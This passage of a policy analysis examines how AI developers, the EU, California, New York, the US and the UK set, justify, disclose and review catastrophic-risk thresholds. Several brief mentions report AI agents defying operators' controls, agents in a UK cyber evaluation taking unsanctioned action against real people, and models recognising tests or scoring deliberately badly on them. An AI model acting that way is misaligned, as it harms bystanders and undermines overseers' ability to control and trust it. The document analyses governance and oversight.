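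Critics disagreed with both the conclusion and the criteria. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the decision looked like a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on technology policy, objected that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Her objection is partly to the method, since a test for sudden, enormous harms will exclude a harm spread over many vulnerable people, however well a company applies it.

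OpenAI's defenders can reply that a framework for catastrophes should not try to cover everything. If every serious harm required the same procedure as a biological weapon, the procedure would become slower and probably weaker. The critics need to show either that persuasion could cause a catastrophe or that OpenAI's other rules are inadequate. Anthropic's policy doesn't cover persuasion either, and thezvi makes a similar complaint about it. A version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safeguards was better than Mythos Preview at running an influence campaign, so the newer model was more dangerous in this area. This has no effect on the formal assessment because the policy doesn't cover persuasion.

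OpenAI published the criteria but not the evidence it weighed under them. It did not identify anyone who advised it on persuasion, and the only publicly known disagreement came from outsiders after the decision. The public record does not show whether OpenAI's own persuasion researchers supported or opposed the removal.

There are other cases like these two. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without clearly justifying the change. A weaker commitment may still be the right one, for example when a company discovers that a test doesn't measure what it was meant to. The company would then have good reason to publish that discovery, because it justifies the change.

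### What companies may leave out

Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a Risk Report for reasons that include complying with the law or a contract and protecting intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy. The duty to disclose each redaction dates only from July 2026, although Anthropic says its previous report already met the standard. The justifications for redactions may be very general.

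Readers can't ask about a paragraph that Anthropic removes without saying so. With a short note, such as "we have removed a description of an obstacle to producing a pathogen", they know that an argument exists and what it concerns, and a qualified reviewer can ask to see it.

In biology, the reasons for a threshold may reveal which obstacles hold up a weapons project. In cybersecurity, a company might justify its threshold by citing a previously unknown flaw that its model found in widely used software. Publishing that example before the software's maker has fixed the flaw would help criminals exploit it.

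A second reason to keep test questions private is that models learn from published text, so a model might score well because it has seen the answers. For example, Anthropic used two biological design tests for Opus 4.8, and the testing company, Dyno Therapeutics, had never published their sequences or objectives.

Neither reason prevents a company from publishing its cut-offs and how it chose them. The Opus 4.8 card does this for some tests. The cut-off for the virology test discussed in previous sections is the average score of the experts who took it, so readers can see the logic even if they would have chosen another level. The cut-off for two longer virology tasks is 0.80, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 on one and 0.89 on the other. The section of the card that lists the cut-offs doesn't explain why 0.80 is notable and 0.77 isn't, though it could do so without revealing anything about the tasks.

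Intellectual property is a weaker reason for redacting information than public safety, because the company is mainly protecting itself. Anthropic may have to hide how it trained a model to stop competitors from copying the method, but the method can also be part of the argument that the model is safe. A company should therefore specify in its redaction note whether it is withholding information for public safety or to protect intellectual property, because readers may be more willing to trust it about a pathogen than about a trade secret.

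More people can check the report within the company. Anthropic gives the full report to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to its regular-clearance staff. Before July, all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the full version. Anthropic narrowed the group because it now has many more employees and because some information important to the risk assessment is highly sensitive.

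Anthropic must send a report to an outside reviewer if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions would keep a reader from judging its conclusions. The reviewer sees nearly everything and must comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. It is unclear whether Anthropic's November announcement triggered this requirement, because the policy calls a model highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research, whereas the announcement was about the company's overall progress.

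### Europe's code of practice

GovAI describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for laws in Europe, California and New York. The laws mostly make publishing such a framework mandatory and let the companies set their own thresholds.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains how they can do so. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it obeys the Act.

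Signatories must define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and describe model capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Signatories may also include risk estimates in the definition. They must then justify how their use of these tiers ensures that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and must include a safety margin for uncertainty.

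This comes closer than any company's policy to requiring the argument described in the previous section, from a threshold to an acceptable level of risk. But the code does not define "acceptable" or require a probability. A company could justify its tiers with a calculation or with a few paragraphs of reasoning, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would decide whether that was enough.

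The code requires less disclosure about outside advice. A company must describe in its framework whether, and by what process, input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decision to go ahead with a model. When it releases a model, it must also report whether such input informed the decision. It can answer "no" to both, and these provisions don't require it to ask experts where a tier should be or to record what they thought.

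The AI Office sees much more than the public does. It receives the full framework within five business days after the company confirms it, and a detailed report on each model, normally by the time the model reaches the market. That report includes the justification for accepting the risk, the safety margin, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Companies publish only summaries, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

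There are good reasons to give a regulator the full argument for a threshold and publish only a summary, especially in biology. This arrangement depends on whether the AI Office employs people who can judge biological arguments. Outside experts can't easily help, since they see only the summary.

The code also requires a change log that explains how and why the company has updated its framework. It covers a form of persuasion, harmful manipulation, as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For these four risks, a company can't replace capability tiers with a looser criterion. OpenAI's governance framework covers manipulation without capability tiers, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

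The duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a company can't be fined merely for departing from the code.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, and how they use third parties to assess that risk.

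SB 53 requires a company to describe how it *approaches* defining its thresholds, so a company could answer by describing only its method. It could truthfully say that its specialists develop threat models and consult outside experts where appropriate, and readers would still learn almost nothing about why the biological threshold is where it is.

If a company makes a material change to its framework, the law requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law requires no such justification for the original threshold, so a company that starts with a lax threshold has less to explain than one that starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it.

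The statute doesn't specify how much detail a justification needs. Suppose a company raises its biological threshold and writes that the new version better reflects its threat model. A court might accept this, or it might find the explanation too general because it would fit almost any change. The duty to justify a change also depends on which document the company treats as its legal framework. Anthropic handles California's definitions in a separate compliance framework, so a change to its voluntary policy may not count as a change to the document that the law covers.

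When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, but these summaries aren't automatically public.

California's redaction rule resembles Anthropic's. Companies can withhold information to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This last requirement is the most useful, because investigators could later compare the stated reason for a redaction with the removed information.

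New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish a framework when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The office will publish annual reports, so it could point out which companies explain their thresholds badly.

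| Rules | In force | What the public can read | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework, justification of material changes, summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
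| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Framework similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely meets California's revenue test, and would be negligible for the largest developers. A public finding that a company had misled people about catastrophic risk could cost it much more in lost customers. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company would therefore take a legal risk by claiming expert support it never had, but not by saying nothing about its experts.

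### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, which California's law does not. An auditor can look at documents that the company would never publish, so audits could narrow the gap between what a company knows about its thresholds and what it discloses. How much they narrow it depends on what the auditor has to check.

Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, "not substantive outcomes". For the novel-weapons threshold, a reviewer could confirm that the board approved the change and that Anthropic consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust and published the new version on time with an entry in the change log. The reviewer would have no reason to ask whether replacing a specialist is the right test.

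An auditor who is not a weapons expert could still check the record behind a threshold. If a company claims that it consulted experts, the auditor could count them, confirm their fields, and compare their written advice with the company's summary. Judging the threshold itself would require knowing as much about weapons as the company's advisers do, and few people know that much.

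## Who can challenge a threshold, and who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Even an auditor who knew as much about weapons as the company's advisers could settle only part of an argument about a threshold. Suppose she checks the company's estimate that its model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of a deadly attack, and finds it sound. A critic may accept the estimate and still want a lower threshold because he thinks that risk is too high. Learning more about weapons would not settle their disagreement, because how much risk people should have to accept is a question of values.

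### What expertise leaves open

Suppose experts agree that one model would cause about ten deaths a year through bad medical advice, and that another would have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. On average, each would cause about ten deaths a year. Some people would treat the two risks alike because every death matters equally. Others would want a far stricter limit on the second because a society can absorb ten deaths but might not recover from a million. Epidemiologists can improve both estimates, but better estimates won't settle which view is right.

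Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs behind any limit on risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain. The British nuclear industry has an explicit rule for the cost of safeguards. Regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below 1 in a million. In between, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. An engineer can calculate that another cooling system would cost £50 million and prevent one death every thousand years, but can't calculate whether that cost is grossly disproportionate.

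Some limits also reflect fairness. In the United States, oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits where they endanger people in schools, hospitals and prisons, although those people's deaths would count the same as anyone else's in a simple total. Fairness is difficult for AI too, because many of the people who would die in an AI-assisted epidemic would never have used the model and may live in countries where the company doesn't sell it.

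Companies often ask an expert a factual question and a value question at once. If a company asks a virologist whether a model gives novices "significant" help, she has to estimate how much it helps and also decide how much help is too much. The company could instead ask her only for the estimate and choose the cut-off itself, so that readers know who made that judgement.

Experts also disagree about the facts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes a lack of stable scientific consensus to rapid technological change. Whoever chooses the tolerance must therefore also choose whose estimates to use. Given the 200-fold gaps among forecasters described earlier, choosing a less worried panel could easily cancel out the effect of making the tolerance ten times stricter.

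### Who has the best claim to decide?

Developers know their own systems best and can adapt quickly. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. For these reasons, *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, supports letting companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims.

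Anthropic had to revise its threshold for automated research twice within four months, and few legislatures could have acted that quickly. This is a good argument for letting developers write capability thresholds. But knowing how a model works doesn't help a company decide how much danger other people should accept. The company also receives the revenue from a release, while most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

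Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk tolerance. Regulators already do this for nuclear plants, aircraft and ships, and they can apply one limit to every company. If they set a limit on risk, they also don't need to prescribe particular safeguards, which might soon be obsolete, because each company can choose how to stay below the limit.

But governments have their own interests. The White House has pressed ahead with advanced AI because it believes the United States must outpace China, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A regulator with that priority might accept more risk than most citizens would, and it would also be accepting risk on behalf of foreigners, who have no vote. Still, voters can at least remove the government that appoints a regulator, which they can't do with a company's chief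 executive.

Most people lack the technical knowledge to estimate these risks, which is the usual objection to consulting the public, but they need much less of it to decide which risks are acceptable. Someone who doesn't know how to grow a virus can still have a view on whether better medicines are worth a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of an epidemic. However, people's answers may depend on how the risk is presented. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is also a risk of about 1% over a century, which sounds much worse.

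Independent bodies are the remaining option, and Anthropic favours them. In its policy, the company recommends that third parties decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether their arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors and standards organisations could do this by voluntary agreement until governments require it. Such a body could catch a company that misjudges its own evidence. But unless someone else had already decided how much risk is acceptable, the body would have to decide that itself.

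These claims are compatible if each party does the part it is suited to. A government could consult the public and then set the risk tolerance, developers could translate that tolerance into capability thresholds, and an independent body could check the translation.

### What 166 experts said

Experts surveyed in 2024 were lukewarm about a similar arrangement. Researchers from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked them who should set thresholds and how. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that 166 of the 379 people they invited took part. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's own network of AI experts and the rest to other AI researchers. Among participants who gave their sector, academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between 20% and 26%. Nearly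 a third of those who gave their location lived in the United States.

Participants read 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, and scored each from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They could also write down their reasons. The average scores on the questions closest to this section were:

| Question | Average scores |
|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | Stakeholder panels 1.08; governments and companies together −0.03; governments alone −0.42; companies now and governments later −1.03; companies alone −1.43 |
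| Who should give input? | Academic and research institutions 1.43; civil society 1.28; intergovernmental organisations 1.19; AI companies 1.12; the people most affected 1.04; the public 0.66 |
| Who should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold? | Accredited third parties 1.28; state actors 0.89; AI companies 0.79 |
| What should a risk tolerance be based on? | Expert opinion 0.63; limits in other industries 0.61; cost-benefit analysis 0.59; the risks people accept in everyday life −0.02 |

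The statement that companies alone should decide how much risk is acceptable was the least popular of the 98. Participants preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. This option is easy to support, partly because nearly everyone who answered belongs to one of those groups, but it doesn't settle who decides when the panel's members disagree.

The researchers gave an example of how governments and companies could set thresholds together, with governments setting outer bounds and companies setting individual thresholds within them. The statement's average score was almost exactly neutral. It isn't among the five statements that divided participants most, so many of them probably had no strong view. The question also covered thresholds of every kind, so participants couldn't directly say that one body should set the tolerance and another the capability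 thresholds.

The experts gave only moderate support to basing a risk tolerance on expert opinion, and they were neutral about matching it to the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. They had good reason to hesitate about that comparison, because drivers choose their risk and benefit from taking it, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may not have chosen the risk or benefited from it.

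Participants agreed much more strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54, the second-highest score in the survey) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below a limit (1.44). People from the private sector were less keen than the others on two practices that would make this harder. They gave an average score of 0.5 to notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, while everyone else gave it 1.33. They gave −0.08 to deriving capability thresholds from risk tolerances, while everyone else gave it 0.70. These gaps are suggestive, but the private-sector group had about 25 people at most.

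Schuett and colleagues also invited comments from the public through the OECD's website, where people had to log in to answer six open questions. Only 45 people responded, and at least three had also taken the survey. Twelve respondents stressed the need for expert assessment and eight the need for public consultation. Such a small group of volunteers can't represent the public, though they may raise points that the survey missed.

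These results warrant some caution. The researchers never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have implied that thresholds are a good idea. Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper that called regulators the most legitimate decision-makers. Two partners who had drafted policy papers on thresholds, including that one, helped check the questionnaire. Participants answered in 2024, before companies had any legal duty to justify their thresholds.

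### How independent is an outside expert?

Accredited third parties, the experts' preferred verifiers, would still need models to test and money to operate, and both usually come from the developers. An evaluator that depends on a company for early access has a reason to soften its public criticism, even if it takes no payment. Confidentiality can also limit public criticism. An evaluator that finds a serious flaw in a company's reasoning but may not publish it can only try to persuade the company.

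People also move between the two sides. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, says it has hired technical experts from top industry labs and formed partnerships with leading AI companies. In the other direction, *Trust but Verify* lists a writer who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' risk summaries under the law the report discusses.

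None of this shows that anyone slanted their conclusions. Few people understand frontier models well, and an evaluation organisation that refused to hire from the companies would understand them less. But someone who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to embarrass it. A waiting period, such as a year between evaluating a company's model and joining its staff, would reduce this conflict of interest, though it might also make evaluation work less attractive to the people who are best at it.

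### Anthropic's rules for external reviewers

Anthropic has more detailed written rules than most developers. Its ban on financial interests and close personal relationships covers the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation. The company must consult its board on the choice of reviewers and, since April 2026, must also get approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This makes it harder for executives to pick a friendly reviewer.

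The rules are weaker on financial and career ties. They exclude only teams that depend *entirely* on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earns 90% of its income from AI developers could qualify. They also don't mention former employees who no longer own shares, or reviewers who hope to be hired.

Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, say where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They may publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, except confidential details such as a model's architecture or size.

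However, reviewers get the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so their objections may appear more than a month after the decision. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews before the board and the Trust see the report, but hasn't promised to. The policy also doesn't require the company to reply to reviewers' objections.

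Anthropic may also divide a report among several reviewers according to their expertise. A biologist can then concentrate on biology, but perhaps nobody outside the company will read the whole argument. That would be a serious gap if the sections share a weakness, such as relying on tests that the models can recognise as tests.

Anthropic has to allow a review only if the report is heavily redacted and the company itself has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated research. The company's own view therefore determines whether it has to let anyone check that view, which is awkward when an outsider suspects that a model has already crossed the threshold, as METR did with the models of July 2026. However, the Trust can demand a public or private review at any time.

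METR's two published reviews of Anthropic's sections on automated research, described earlier, show why a written review is more useful than a verdict. METR agreed both times that the catastrophic risk was low, so approval alone would have hidden its objections to the staff survey and its doubts about the threshold. Anthropic could have vetoed the first review, but its current rules for formal reviewers give it no veto except to protect confidential information.

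Employees can challenge the company too. Anthropic lets them report breaches of its policy anonymously, and if the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. But the reporting system covers only breaches, so an employee who thinks the company is faithfully applying a bad threshold would have to argue the point internally or go public. In a public statement in July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, CBS News reported.

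### America's secret threshold

The US government now has its own threshold, but the public can't read it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials had finished the confidential testing framework by early August. According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the White House to release the framework.

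The order concerns cyber capabilities. A group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) develops classified tests, and the agency's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to do well on them, or deliberately badly, and a foreign government could learn what US officials fear most.

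In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts this reasoning for the tests but not for the threshold. Export controls offer a precedent. For decades, the government has published the technical limits above which encryption or computer hardware is controlled, while keeping its own assessment methods classified, so companies could work out their obligations in advance. De Mooy wants the same for AI, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether officials will want to review its model.

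She also objects that a developer has no defined way to appeal. She wants the government to give written reasons for each decision and let another authority hear appeals. She would also set a maximum length for reviews, after which the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Government decisions can also harm a company's customers. According to De Mooy, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer, and businesses that relied on them had no warning.

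Automatic release at the deadline is the most debatable of her proposals. It protects companies from indefinite delay, but if the agency were slow or understaffed, a dangerous model would be released by default. The government could instead have one extension, provided it gave its reasons in writing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the separate problem that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with relevant expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments before cleared officials make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and would be independent of the developers, since they take no money from them. But they depend on the Department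 of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be less clearly independent of the official whose work they were checking.

Neither critic's reforms would necessarily reveal how much risk the government accepts. If the capability threshold were published, developers would know when to expect a review, but officials could still clear a model without stating what chance of a major cyberattack they would accept.

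More recent federal guidance leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. On 16 October three agencies, including the NSA, published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents defy their operators' controls during training or testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, under these practices, developers should have independent auditors assess their controls, then start or resume a training run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

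### Britain tests models but doesn't set the limit

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes much more of its work. It has about 100 employees and £360 million in government money, whereas its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million this year, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, said in an interview that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". State evaluators also have an advantage over private ones because they can use national security information in their assessments, as the institute pointed out in 2024.

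They still depend on the companies and on the American government. The institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos. By September, according to the institute, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In October, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that, according to Britain's AI minister, the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He admitted that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relies on other countries' technology.

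On 12 October the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it considers most urgent and how it will develop them with industry and others. Working with companies gives the institute better information about what is feasible, but it also risks letting "best practice" come to mean whatever the companies already find convenient.

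Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes the institute's findings as non-binding, so even a damning test result wouldn't oblige a company to do anything. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic object to the lack of standardisation between British and American tests. Their objection is fair, because two governments could reach different conclusions about the same model just by testing it differently.

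Evaluators can cause harm themselves. During one of the institute's cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and published an investigation. If something similar happened in a confidential American review, the public might never find out.

### One limit for every developer?

Suppose ten developers each accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk that their models cause a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, society faces a total yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, which nobody decided was acceptable. An eleventh developer would raise the total further. Only someone with authority over all the developers can limit the total, and this may be the best argument for giving the decision to governments.

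A government would then have to divide the total among the companies. Equal shares would let a small newcomer create as much risk as the largest developer, while shares based on size would reward the companies already ahead. Either choice would affect competition, so companies would lobby hard over it.

Governments could share capability thresholds more easily than risk budgets. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues discuss a capability threshold for AI that automates AI research. If slowing down becomes necessary, they would first specify when such automation is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company exceeded that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than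 harm. They also warn against creating a regulatory system that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

Many experts favour common limits. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues gave internationally harmonised thresholds an average score of 1.14, and Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their standards of evidence to prevent a race to the bottom. But a common threshold that is too high would apply everywhere, whereas some companies might have been more careful if they had set their own. A common minimum standard would avoid part of this problem because companies could still choose a stricter threshold, though competition would discourage them.

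### Who answers if the threshold was wrong?

A disaster doesn't by itself prove that anyone made a mistake. If a panel put the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and an attack succeeds in the first year, its estimate may still have been right. Investigators would have to examine what the experts knew, what they told the company and what the company did with it.

Holding experts financially responsible for their estimates would probably backfire. If people could sue a virologist for an estimate that turned out too low, but never for one that was too high, she would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger or refuse to take part. It is fairer to expect her to be honest about the evidence and her own interests, and to hold whoever accepted the risk responsible for the decision.

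For most thresholds today, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. In the public consultation, 13 of the 45 participants wanted accountability and liability requirements for systems that exceed a threshold. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even where its own threshold is lax, but it works poorly for the largest harms. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion in damage, it could pay at most a tenth of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to be careful. No payment can compensate the dead either, which is why regulators in other dangerous industries also set limits in advance.

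A government that sets the limit takes on some of the responsibility. A company that complied could argue that it had done what the public's representatives asked. That argument is reasonable if the limit is public and officials checked the company's evidence properly. Under the American arrangement, a company could make the argument without those conditions being met. As De Mooy notes, it could advertise that its model had completed the government's review even though outsiders cannot see what the review required.

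De Mooy proposes requiring the reviewing authority to notify Congress or an inspector general, an internal government watchdog, if it fails to report on its work. She also wants each decision to come with written reasons tied to published standards. After an attack, those reasons would help investigators find out whether officials had underestimated the danger or had understood and accepted it.
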